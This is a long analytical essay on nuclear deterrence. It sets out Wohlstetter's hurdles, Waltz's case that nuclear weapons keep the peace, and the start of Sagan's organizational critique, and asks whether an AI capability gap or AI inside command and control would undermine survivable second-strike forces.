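# Waltz's conditions for nuclear stability, and whether superhuman AI would erode them

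## Nuclear deterrence and the question AI raises

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it through most of the Cold War, and the nine states that now have nuclear weapons still rely on it. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about how robust it is, and since the 1980s about whether it would work among many nuclear-armed states as well as it appeared to work between two. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on both arguments because deterrence depends on technical facts, such as how hard it is to find a submarine, and on the judgement of leaders who may have only minutes to decide.

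### Deterrence, defence and the first strike

A state defends itself by making an attack fail, for example by shooting down bombers or holding the border. It deters an attack by making the attacker expect what strategists call unacceptable damage, meaning harm so great that no expected gain would be worth it. A country can therefore deter an attack even if it could not stop a single incoming missile.

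An attacker could try to avoid retaliation by destroying the victim's nuclear weapons before the victim can use them. This is called a first strike, and it is disarming if nothing able to retaliate survives. It is a form of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A country can guard against a disarming strike by keeping a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both nuclear powers keep such a force.

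Governments may consider attacking first for quite different reasons. A state starts a preventive war to stop a weaker rival from becoming stronger in the years ahead, so it can choose when to attack. It launches a pre-emptive strike to blunt an attack that it believes is about to come. In that case it thinks it has days or hours to act, and it may be wrong about what the other side intends. Worse, the other side may see the preparations and conclude that it is about to be attacked.

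### Why owning bombs is not enough

Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) remains the standard statement of why a second-strike force is difficult to build. Wohlstetter directed studies of strategic airpower at the RAND Corporation, a research organization under contract to the US Air Force. He disagreed with the many Western politicians and commentators who, by the late 1950s, thought deterrence was automatic because neither side would dare attack when both had hydrogen bombs.

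Wohlstetter's best-known target was an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, in which the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that only a madman would attack even then. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were scattered over ten sites, each in a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the crater, each bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Wohlstetter did not show how he calculated this figure, so readers cannot check it, but his argument that deterrence depends on the force left after an attack does not require it.

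He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its air and missile defences, and destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. A force that fails at any one hurdle does not deter, however well it does at the others. The losses also compound. If four-fifths of the remaining force cleared each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of the original force would destroy its targets.

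Buying more of everything would not have protected the defender either. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers cost about $500 million over five years, including tankers and other equipment, and that a single $16 million missile might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or more.

Wohlstetter was just as sceptical that any nuclear war would mean extinction for whoever started it. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. A Soviet leader who expected smaller losses, and who feared a disastrous defeat or an American attack if he waited, might sensibly strike first. Wohlstetter also warned against relying on uncertainty to prevent an attack, since the attacker can wait until the odds look good. Still, he thought deterrence was feasible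 if governments kept working at it as the technology changed.

### Where states put their weapons

Most of that work has gone into the second hurdle, survival, and the nuclear powers have settled on a few ways to achieve it.

A silo is a hardened underground launch tube. Silo locations are known, so the missiles depend on concrete, steel and their large number for protection. To destroy them all, an attacker has to land an accurate warhead very close to each one. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, each with a single warhead, so an attacker would use at least as many warheads as it destroyed. China has recently filled three large new silo fields. A silo cannot move, and any improvement in the accuracy of an opponent's missiles makes it less safe.

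Russia and China both use road-mobile launchers, which are large trucks that can carry and fire a missile. Crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them often, so an attacker needs to know where each one will be when the warhead arrives. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has none because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways.

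Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with considerable distortion. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other under water. An attacker would also have to catch all of them at once, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. American submarines usually carry well below the maximum, with four or five warheads on each missile instead of the eight that would fit. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear deterrent.

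Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they survive an attack mainly by taking off before it hits. Their advantage over missiles is that a commander can launch them on an ambiguous warning and then call them back. But they protect a state against a surprise attack only if they are kept ready to fly. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons into storage, and ground crews would need days or weeks to reload the planes.

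A state that uses several of these methods gains protection as well as extra weapons, because learning to track submarines does not help an attacker destroy silos. The United States combines silos, submarines and bombers, an arrangement known as the triad.

### Command and control

A missile that survives an attack is useless if no order reaches it. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, people, rules and communications that states use to detect nuclear attacks and to order or withhold nuclear strikes. The system has to deliver a valid order during an attack and prevent a launch at any other time. Measures that help with one of these tasks often hurt the other. Wohlstetter noticed early that spreading authority among many dispersed units makes a force harder to paralyse but raises the risk of an accident. He also saw that the platforms best at hiding, especially submarines,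 would have the most trouble receiving orders, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres.

A government that doubts whether its missiles or communications would survive an attack can also choose launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. This saves silo missiles from destruction, but the government has to trust its sensors and has little time to reconsider, since an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. High alert makes launch on warning possible but does not commit a government to it.

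### Arsenals in 2026, and the end of treaty limits

The most widely used public estimates of warhead numbers come from a small group of analysts who publish through both SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists. The table gives the 2026 figures from their running tally, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). "Deployed" covers warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile adds warheads in military storage, and the total adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

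| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | a few | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | about 4,010 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

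The American figures rest on official disclosures up to 2023, while those for Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea are much rougher. The world total has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, but it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and the number available for use is rising again. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Even so, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says that the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon has predicted for China in 2030 would be about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile.

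No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the last agreement between Washington and Moscow, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. (The table shows higher numbers partly because it counts weapons stored at bomber bases.) The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a treaty cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year and received no formal reply. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Moscow would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

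If that restraint broke down, both sides could nearly double their deployed arsenals, though the Federation of American Scientists considers a full build-up highly unlikely. They would add weapons to bombers first. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. The loss of information may matter sooner than any growth in numbers, because planners who don't know what forces a rival has tend to assume the worst. New START gave each side inspections and regular data on the other's forces until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

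Diplomacy has produced little to replace it. In October 2026 Moscow saw no preconditions for resuming talks with Washington on strategic stability, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to the Reuters account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons. Rovere had given the same number, and Wohlstetter's reply still holds that ten would be enough only if they could survive an attack and reach their targets.

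### Waltz, Sagan and two questions about AI

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that nuclear weapons make war between their owners very unlikely, and that their slow spread to more states would do more good than harm. His argument depends on conditions including that forces can survive an attack and that weapons stay under control. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the military organizations that handle nuclear weapons often behave in ways that break such conditions. In their joint book, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz argues that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse".

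Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, since Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is true of the stakes but less clearly true of the evidence, because a single disaster would not show how likely it had been.

AI enters this dispute in two places, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

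One question concerns an AI capability gap, meaning one state's lead over another in the AI it can use for research, production, intelligence and military operations. In the extreme case, the leader has superhuman AI and its rival has nothing comparable. Superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts in most fields, including weapons research and intelligence analysis. Lalwani described three ways such a lead might defeat retaliation. The leader could locate and destroy every enemy weapon, disable the enemy's command and communications, or build missile defences good enough to stop any remaining weapons. These correspond closely to the hurdles to retaliation that Wohlstetter listed in 1959.

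If any of the three worked, retaliation would no longer be credible, and the country leading in AI could coerce its rivals in ways that no state has been able to coerce a major nuclear power. Otherwise, a lead in AI would be limited in the same way as America's economic lead over Russia. Winter-Levy noted on the same 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough.

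The other question concerns AI inside nuclear command and control, and it would arise even between states with identical technology. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for nuclear limits. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into these systems. He fears that faster, AI-assisted warfare will leave commanders less time to think, and that leaders under stress will trust a machine's confident-sounding output over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to many of these systems, but they assume it is used mainly for support work such as maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, not for targeting or launch decisions. Secrecy prevents outsiders from determining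 how it is actually used. Governments increasingly agree that a human must authorize any launch, but Kimball points out that they have no shared definition of what that requires.

The capability gap mainly threatens the survivable forces on which Waltz's argument depends, creating the danger that a state will attack deliberately because it is confident of escaping retaliation. Using AI in the command system creates a danger closer to Sagan's concerns, that an organization that believes its procedures are sound will misread the evidence and start a war. A wide capability gap could also encourage this use of AI, because a government that suspects its missiles would no longer survive a first strike has a strong reason to adopt launch on warning, and then to want software that interprets sensor data faster than its officers can.

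## Waltz's case: why nuclear weapons keep the peace

Waltz published his argument in 1981 as an Adelphi Paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. By then the great powers had gone 35 years without a general war, compared with 21 years between the two world wars. Waltz found it odd that most writers on the spread of nuclear weapons still expected future nuclear states to do to one another what the existing ones had never done. He thought the peace had lasted because, after 1945, there were only two great powers and both acquired nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he restated the nuclear half of the case as an attack on two common beliefs, that deterrence is hard to maintain and that its failure would mean Armageddon.

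Each change gives a separate reason to expect peace, and either could fail while the other held. Waltz founded neorealism, which starts from the fact that no authority above states protects them, so each must look after its own security. In this theory, the number of great powers is part of the structure of the international system, while weapons belong to particular states. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) discussed the two separately and doubted that the number of great powers alone could explain the peace. He thought the Americans and the Soviets distrusted each other so deeply that, in earlier times, one of their crises might easily have drawn them into war.

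### Two great powers

Bipolarity means a system with two great powers, and multipolarity means three or more. A great power in a multipolar system needs allies and can never be sure of them. Before 1914, the partners on each side were so nearly equal in power that losing one would have endangered the others. If Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. The weakest or most adventurous partner could therefore commit the whole alliance. Waltz contrasted this with 1956, when the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The United States could discipline its two main allies at little risk because they needed its protection far more than it needed theirs.

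The superpowers balanced each other by building up their own strength. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's, followed by West Germany with 11.5 per cent. Waltz thought this made strength easier to judge. A government can estimate its own forces and those of one rival fairly well, but it has much more trouble guessing which members of an opposing coalition will fight and how well they will fight together.

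In a bipolar world it is also obvious where the danger lies. Neville Chamberlain could treat the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938 as a quarrel among people of whom the British knew nothing. Harry Truman could not say the same of Korea in 1950, since a Soviet gain anywhere looked like an American loss. The cost of so much attention is overreaction, which Waltz considered the typical fault of two great powers, as miscalculation is of several. He preferred overreaction, because at worst it wastes money on unnecessary arms and possibly leads to limited wars, while miscalculation can let events drift until they threaten the whole balance. (The limited wars included Korea and Vietnam, so people who lived there might have weighed the two faults differently.)

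There is little historical evidence that bipolarity keeps the peace. Mearsheimer (2009), another leading realist, points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that multipolar Europe had no war between its great powers from 1815 to 1853, or from 1871 to 1914. Both periods were longer than the 35 years that Waltz set out to explain. The peace since 1945 has now outlasted them, but Waltz mainly compares a conventional world of several powers with a nuclear world of two, which does not separate the effect of bipolarity from that of nuclear weapons. The peace continued after the Soviet Union's collapse ended bipolarity in 1991, which is some evidence that nuclear weapons, or something else, mattered more than bipolarity. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that major war was becoming obsolete anyway.

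### Why nuclear wars are easier to foresee

Waltz's argument begins with why leaders start conventional wars. They are often unsure of winning, but they go ahead because they expect any defeat to be slow and bearable. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory although they thought their forces were evenly matched. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a plan that depended on a series of lucky events, including a German victory over the Soviet Union and a loss of American resolve after a year or two. Waltz argued that in such cases uncertainty about the outcome does little to restrain leaders, because they can still hope to win.

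When both sides have nuclear weapons, leaders have to ask whether their country would survive, and they can answer without knowing much about the balance of forces. An attacker could lose at least one city for each warhead its victim can still deliver. Waltz thought that once leaders are asking whether they would lose one city or two, or two cities or ten, they stop thinking about running risks and start looking for ways to avoid them. In a passage that Sagan quotes, Waltz wrote that peace then rests on "easy calculations of what one country can do to another", and that a man in the street can make them as well as a political leader.

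Technical progress upsets these calculations less than it upset older ones. When Britain built HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the range and power of the ship's guns made existing battleships obsolete, because battleships fight other battleships. Missiles normally don't fight each other, so a better Soviet missile left an American one just as able to destroy Moscow, provided the American missile survived on the ground. Waltz took this point from Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists.

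Nuclear weapons also remove some of the reasons for fighting. A country that relies on conventional defence wants territory to fall back on, and may go to war to get it, but a deterrent force works about as well from a small country as from a large one. Because people usually care more about keeping their own land than others care about taking it, a threat to retaliate in defence of the homeland is easy to believe.

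A nuclear threat becomes less convincing when the territory at stake is further from home or its ownership is disputed. Waltz accepted that nuclear weapons would not protect the territories that Israel occupied. He also thought the United States could fight for years in South-East Asia because neither great power had a vital interest there. He therefore claimed only that nuclear weapons prevent major wars between their owners and keep the remaining wars small.

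### The conditions

None of this follows from merely owning a bomb. Waltz set three requirements for the force itself:

- Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm.
- The weapons must be safe from accidental and unauthorized use.

The word "appear" matters because deterrence depends on how strong the attacker believes a force is, even if that belief is too high or too low. Under the rule about early firing, launch on warning cannot replace survivable weapons, however reliably it would produce retaliation. Waltz did not apply this rule quite consistently. When he discussed the vulnerability of American silos, he counted the chance that Washington would launch on warning among the uncertainties that would deter Moscow.

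Waltz's argument also depends on some wider conditions, which he did not list together. One is that the victim of an attack can inflict unacceptable damage in return. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, defined this for the Soviet Union at different times as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its people and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two of them might survive to fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. He set no lower threshold because he thought leaders are deterred by being unable to know how much they would suffer.

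Leaders must also be sensitive to the harm their actions could bring on them. This is a weaker requirement than rationality, and Waltz chose his examples to show how weak it is. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi and Anwar Sadat allowed Libya and Egypt to exchange commando and air raids in 1977 but kept the fighting limited.

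Hitler is a harder example. Waltz believed nuclear weapons would almost certainly have deterred him between 1936 and 1939, when Hitler's calculations were realistic, but could imagine him firing them in 1945 whatever the consequences for Germany. For that case Waltz relied on two other safeguards: subordinates may refuse orders from a ruler who has visibly lost, as they apparently did when Hitler ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and no enemy would press a nuclear state to the point of total defeat. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither depends on the leader's own fear of the consequences.

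The two remaining conditions are that the calculations stay simple, for the reasons already given, and that nuclear weapons spread slowly.

### Certain damage, uncertain retaliation

For Waltz, deterrence requires leaders to be certain that the damage could be immense, but not that the victim would retaliate, because a small chance of an immense loss is enough to stop them. He therefore wrote in one place that uncertainty causes wars, meaning uncertainty about the damage, and in another that uncertainty deters, meaning uncertainty about retaliation. Readers who notice only the first remark mistakenly conclude that he thought deterrence needs certain retaliation.

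A simple calculation shows how small the chance can be. Suppose that an attacker gains *G* if the victim does not retaliate, loses *L* if the victim does, and neither gains nor loses by staying at home. If the probability of retaliation is *p*, attacking pays on average only when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means that

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain from an attack is 1 and the loss from retaliation is 99, attacking makes sense only when the risk of retaliation is below 1 per cent, so a government that is 98 per cent sure of escaping retaliation should still not attack. In a conventional war where the loss from defeat would about equal the gain from victory, by the same formula, attacking makes sense whenever the chance of success is better than even. Waltz likewise argued that a country can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks success is probable, but can sensibly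 attack a nuclear state only if it thinks success is assured.

Waltz would have disliked these numbers, since he quoted with approval the political scientist Patrick Morgan's remark that anyone who tries to compute the cost of a nuclear war has missed the point. But they help explain why he worried so little about a problem that troubled other strategists. Once deterrence has failed, a government gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may provoke more strikes on its own. A ruthless enemy might therefore expect it to hold back. Waltz replied that strategists should worry less about the victim's reasons for restraint and more about the attacker's risks. The attacker would lose its cities if the victim didn't reason so coolly after a nuclear attack, so it would need to be almost certain that the victim would. Wohlstetter had warned that an attacker can wait until the odds look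 good, but in this example they would have to be better than 99 to 1.

However, the formula holds only if the attacker loses nothing by waiting. If a government expects to lose *S* by doing nothing, because it faces collapse or believes that an attack is coming, the threshold rises to (*G* + *S*) / (*G* + *L*). With *S* at 50, striking first is the better choice at any risk of retaliation below 51 per cent.

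Wohlstetter described a Soviet leader who strikes first because he fears a disastrous defeat or an American attack. Waltz responded by asking how defeat in a peripheral war could be disastrous, how a nuclear strike on an enemy with a second-strike force would save a failing regime, and what other governments would be doing in the meantime. He called it silly to think that Moscow would attack the United States because of unrest at home, but he conceded that it was not silly to think Moscow might attack if it believed an American strike was about to come. He answered that no country would goad a nuclear adversary in desperate straits. Deterrence would then depend as much on the good sense of the desperate country's opponent as on weapons.

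### Why ten weapons might be enough

Waltz expected even poor states to meet his force requirements cheaply. Warheads are small, light and easy to move, and he saw no reason why governments could not hide them if, as everybody believed, terrorists could. A lesser nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its neighbours infer that it had more. Waltz argued that an attacker trying to disarm such a state would have to know, and be certain that it knew, how many weapons existed, where each one was, and that none would move or fire before the strike landed.

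Waltz cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying them all. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten weapons, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. To reduce the risk of any surviving to 1 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each. A surviving weapon still has to clear the later hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. But even if each survivor had only a 40 per cent chance of being fired and reaching its target, an attacker with the 90 per cent success rate would face about a one in three chance of a nuclear explosion at home.

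These figures assume the chances are independent. An attacker who had penetrated the communications that reveal every weapon's position might destroy all ten together, and ten weapons would then give very little more protection than one.

The Cuban missile crisis supports Waltz only in part, because the nuclear risk made American leaders hesitate but did not rule out an attack. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest of his book with Sagan, accepts that Washington was restrained by fear of the missiles that would survive an American strike. But American leaders entered the confrontation even though Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought it "could well lead to general war". The reviewer believes that without a settlement they would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, even though they expected some of the missiles to be ready to fire.

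China was a harder case for Waltz because its adversary was a superpower. In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen credited China with 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, a similar number of intermediate-range ones, and 80 obsolete bombers. Galen doubted that many of them would work or get through, and thought that the Soviet Union had located virtually every one. Waltz stressed the word "virtually", because it meant that Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying them all. The ten largest Soviet cities contained about a quarter of the country's industry and of its urban population. He could think of no Soviet objective in China worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, with no assurance that Moscow would be spared.

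A state that is still building its first nuclear weapon has no weapons to hide or retaliate with. Waltz admitted that a preventive strike looks most promising at that stage. Israel had just made one, against an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981. He expected such strikes to achieve little, because the victim could start again, and the attacker would have to keep attacking or occupy the country.

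### Arms races, and the exception for missile defence

If the ability to destroy a few cities is enough to deter an attack, the size of the other side's arsenal hardly matters. The United States had about ten thousand strategic warheads around 1980 and the Soviet Union about six thousand, and Waltz thought neither would have been safer with a different ratio. He cited an estimate that the most effective Soviet attack possible on American forces at ordinary readiness in the mid-1980s would leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. A thousand of these, roughly the load of six submarines armed with Poseidon missiles, could destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets.

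Waltz argued that a nuclear arms race makes sense only if one side might achieve a disarming first strike. Otherwise a state can build enough weapons to deter an attack and ignore what its rivals add. He quoted the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who said that France set its forces at the level needed for a credible deterrent, however the strategic situation developed elsewhere. Waltz expected new nuclear states to do the same and to spend less on conventional forces. He thought nuclear weapons gave Pakistan an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

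American leaders in the 1950s thought that the balance of forces mattered a great deal. According to The National Interest, Eisenhower and Kennedy both believed that the United States could limit Soviet retaliation if it struck fast and hard enough. Eisenhower's military chiefs wrote of holding damage to "nationally manageable proportions". Kennedy learned only in September 1963 that clear American superiority was over. Waltz could reply that the early Soviet force was too exposed to count as a second-strike force. But he also argued that small and crude forces deter, and that the nuclear powers had come safely through the years when they had only such forces. Either the two presidents misjudged how much the balance mattered, or it mattered for longer than Waltz allowed.

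Waltz wrote that faster innovation did not matter very much "short of an antiballistic missile (ABM) breakthrough", the one technical advance he named that could upset the balance. Because missile defences fight missiles, they could make existing ones obsolete, as the *Dreadnought* did to older battleships. If a defence could stop nearly every weapon that survived a first strike, an attacker could again hope to escape with bearable losses, and both sides would have to compare numbers of warheads and interceptors.

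Waltz made this exception in passing and did not say how good the defence would have to be. If even one explosion is too many, it would have to be nearly perfect. An attacker facing fifty surviving warheads would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of stopping each one to keep the risk of any getting through below 1 per cent.

Much weaker defences could still provoke an arms race. In 1967 McNamara proposed a $5 billion system to protect the United States against a Chinese attack. Waltz thought the system might have prompted the Soviet Union to build more arms if Washington had persisted. He also thought it was pointless, since China would have attacked only after a monumental miscalculation.

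Waltz named missile defence as the exception, but his reasoning applies to other advances too. He wrote in 1988 that a state can limit its nuclear forces so long as no other state can improve its own enough to gain a disarming first strike. By that standard, a method of finding every submarine and mobile missile would upset the balance as surely as a perfect missile defence. In 1981 he considered such a change so remote that he called the Soviet-American balance of terror indestructible. He based that judgement on the thousands of warheads on each side and the impossibility of destroying enough of them, which depended on the technology of the time.

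### More nuclear states, and how fast

Waltz did not think the spread of nuclear weapons would turn a bipolar world into a multipolar one, because a great power needs much more than nuclear weapons. The United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods in 1981 and the Soviet Union about half as much, and each could generate every kind of military power on a scale no other state could match. Middle-sized states could not catch up by combining their arsenals, because a decision to use nuclear weapons may be a decision to commit suicide, and Waltz agreed with Charles de Gaulle that no nation would leave that decision to another. He accepted that additional nuclear states complicate an attacker's calculations, but thought this makes attackers more cautious. A Soviet leader planning a move in Europe, for example, had to consider that Britain or France might retaliate and draw in the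 United States.

Waltz's nuclear argument does not imply that bipolarity would survive the rise of a new great power. By his test, bipolarity would end if a third state could compete militarily with the first two, as China may be starting to do. Waltz repeated in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of great powers grows. A three-way rivalry would therefore remove the advantages he saw in bipolarity. The nuclear argument would still hold only if leaders could easily see what each rival could do to them.

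Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either no spread or a rapid one, because governments need time to learn to live with the weapons and to understand the limits they impose. The weapons have spread slowly so far. In *Waltz Responds*, he recalled Kennedy's 1963 speculation that fifteen to twenty countries might be able to deploy nuclear weapons by 1975. The number of nuclear-armed countries peaked at ten, when some of the Soviet Union's successor states inherited weapons, then dropped to seven and later rose to nine. Waltz attributed the slow spread to most countries feeling safe enough without nuclear weapons, and gave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty no credit for it.

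Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly because rapid changes in international conditions can be unsettling. An abrupt change in what the existing nuclear states can do to each other would be unsettling in the same way as the rapid arrival of new ones.

### Prediction or advice?

Waltz often wrote about what a country can "sensibly" do, which leaves open whether governments are sensible. He refused to assume that states act rationally, and Mearsheimer considers this a weakness of his whole theory of international politics. Waltz expected states to blunder often, and competition among them to punish the blunderers and reward the prudent. Mearsheimer concludes that such a theory cannot predict what states will do, so it cannot reliably predict the results, and that it works best as advice on how to survive.

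The objection is less damaging to Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons, where he did predict behaviour. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he asserted that every new nuclear state, however bad its reputation, had behaved exactly like the old ones. He also assumed little about leaders except that they avoid catastrophic risks, although Sagan found a passage in which Waltz conceded that this could "for convenience" be called an assumption of rationality. But the nuclear argument loses some of the support that competition gives his general theory. A state and its neighbours can learn from its defeat in a conventional war, but leaders who misjudge a nuclear crisis may not get a second chance, so they have to be prudent already.

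The retaliation threshold also treats war as something one side decides to start. The National Interest objects that many wars grow out of confrontations in which neither side wants to fight but neither will give way. In 1939, Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland. If two nuclear powers in such a dispute both believed Waltz, each would expect the other to yield and so have a reason to stand firm. The strategist Thomas Schelling called these confrontations contests in risk-taking. The danger can build up even when no single step looks reckless, because ten steps that each carry a 1 per cent chance of war together carry nearly a 10 per cent chance.

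Waltz's best reply is that the side defending its own territory usually cares more, and that both sides know it. He could point to Berlin, where Soviet probes were tentative and reversible. By his own account, though, the reply is weakest where both sides' claims are in dispute, which is where such contests are most likely.

Waltz thought that even a nuclear war would probably stop early, because "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would sober everyone. This is the least supported part of his case. The reviewer in The National Interest finds no evidence for it in Waltz's text, and quotes Eisenhower's private view that once a nuclear exchange had begun, the United States could not stop until it had finished off the enemy. Deterrence does not depend on the claim, and may even work better if leaders disbelieve it. But Waltz needs it to justify welcoming more nuclear states, because a small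 chance of nuclear war is easier to accept if the war would stay small.

Waltz's predictions were least accurate about weapons building. By his logic, strategic arms races were pointless, but both superpowers kept adding to arsenals that were already more than sufficient. Waltz admitted this was puzzling and thought the explanation had to lie in the two countries' domestic affairs. The superpowers also planned for wars that, by his logic, they had no reason to fight. In July 1980 President Carter signed a directive that covered the possibility of a limited and perhaps prolonged nuclear war. Waltz answered that planners like to offer presidents a range of choices, but that presidents shy away from using them.

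That answer defends the prediction that leaders will not start a nuclear war, but it doesn't show that governments will meet the three force requirements, which depend on how they build, deploy and guard their weapons. If domestic politics and military habit could produce thousands of unnecessary warheads, they could also produce exposed bases and unsafe procedures. Sagan based his reply to Waltz on evidence that they had.

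## Sagan's case: organizations do not behave as deterrence theory assumes

Scott Sagan of Stanford University researched accidents before he debated Waltz. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied how the US military had handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He found dangerous incidents that higher authorities had never heard about or had failed to recognize as dangerous. He built a wider theory on this work in a 1994 article, *The Perils of Proliferation*, which he later revised as his half of the joint book with Waltz.

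Earlier critics of deterrence mostly worried that some leaders might lack the intelligence or emotional stability to make it work. Waltz could answer that Amin and Gaddafi drew back when they saw danger. Sagan's objection applies even to leaders who want to act rationally, because they depend on large organizations to supply information, propose options and carry out orders, and those organizations have their own habits and interests. He argued that professional militaries are unlikely to do what stable deterrence requires without strong civilian control.

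### Bounded rationality and divided interests

No organization can gather all the relevant facts and work out the best response, so its members simplify. Theorists call this bounded rationality. Staff follow standard procedures instead of reasoning out each decision, because large numbers of people could not otherwise coordinate. They often accept the first option that is good enough, and they look for trouble where training and experience have taught them to look. They are also prone to goal displacement, pursuing a narrow measure of success until they lose sight of its purpose. A bomber command that judges itself by how many aircraft it owns, for example, may overlook how many would survive an attack.

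Organizations also contain groups that want different things. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Sagan quotes, gave the examples of sales and production departments in firms, and doctors and administrators in hospitals. In the armed forces, the crews who operate weapons have different interests from their commanders, as does each service from the joint staff above it. An air force may sensibly protect its budget and independence but make the country less safe by doing so.

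Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States, partly because far more is known about its nuclear operations than about any other country's. He also considered the United States a tough test of his theory, because its military is highly professional and under firm civilian control. If American officers behaved as he predicted, he expected officers to behave worse in countries with weaker civilian control.

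### How Sagan's requirements compare with Waltz's

Sagan tested three requirements that he drew from deterrence theory itself:

- A state with nuclear weapons must not start a preventive war against a rival that is still building them.
- Both states must be able to inflict unacceptable damage with forces that would survive a first strike.
- Nuclear arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

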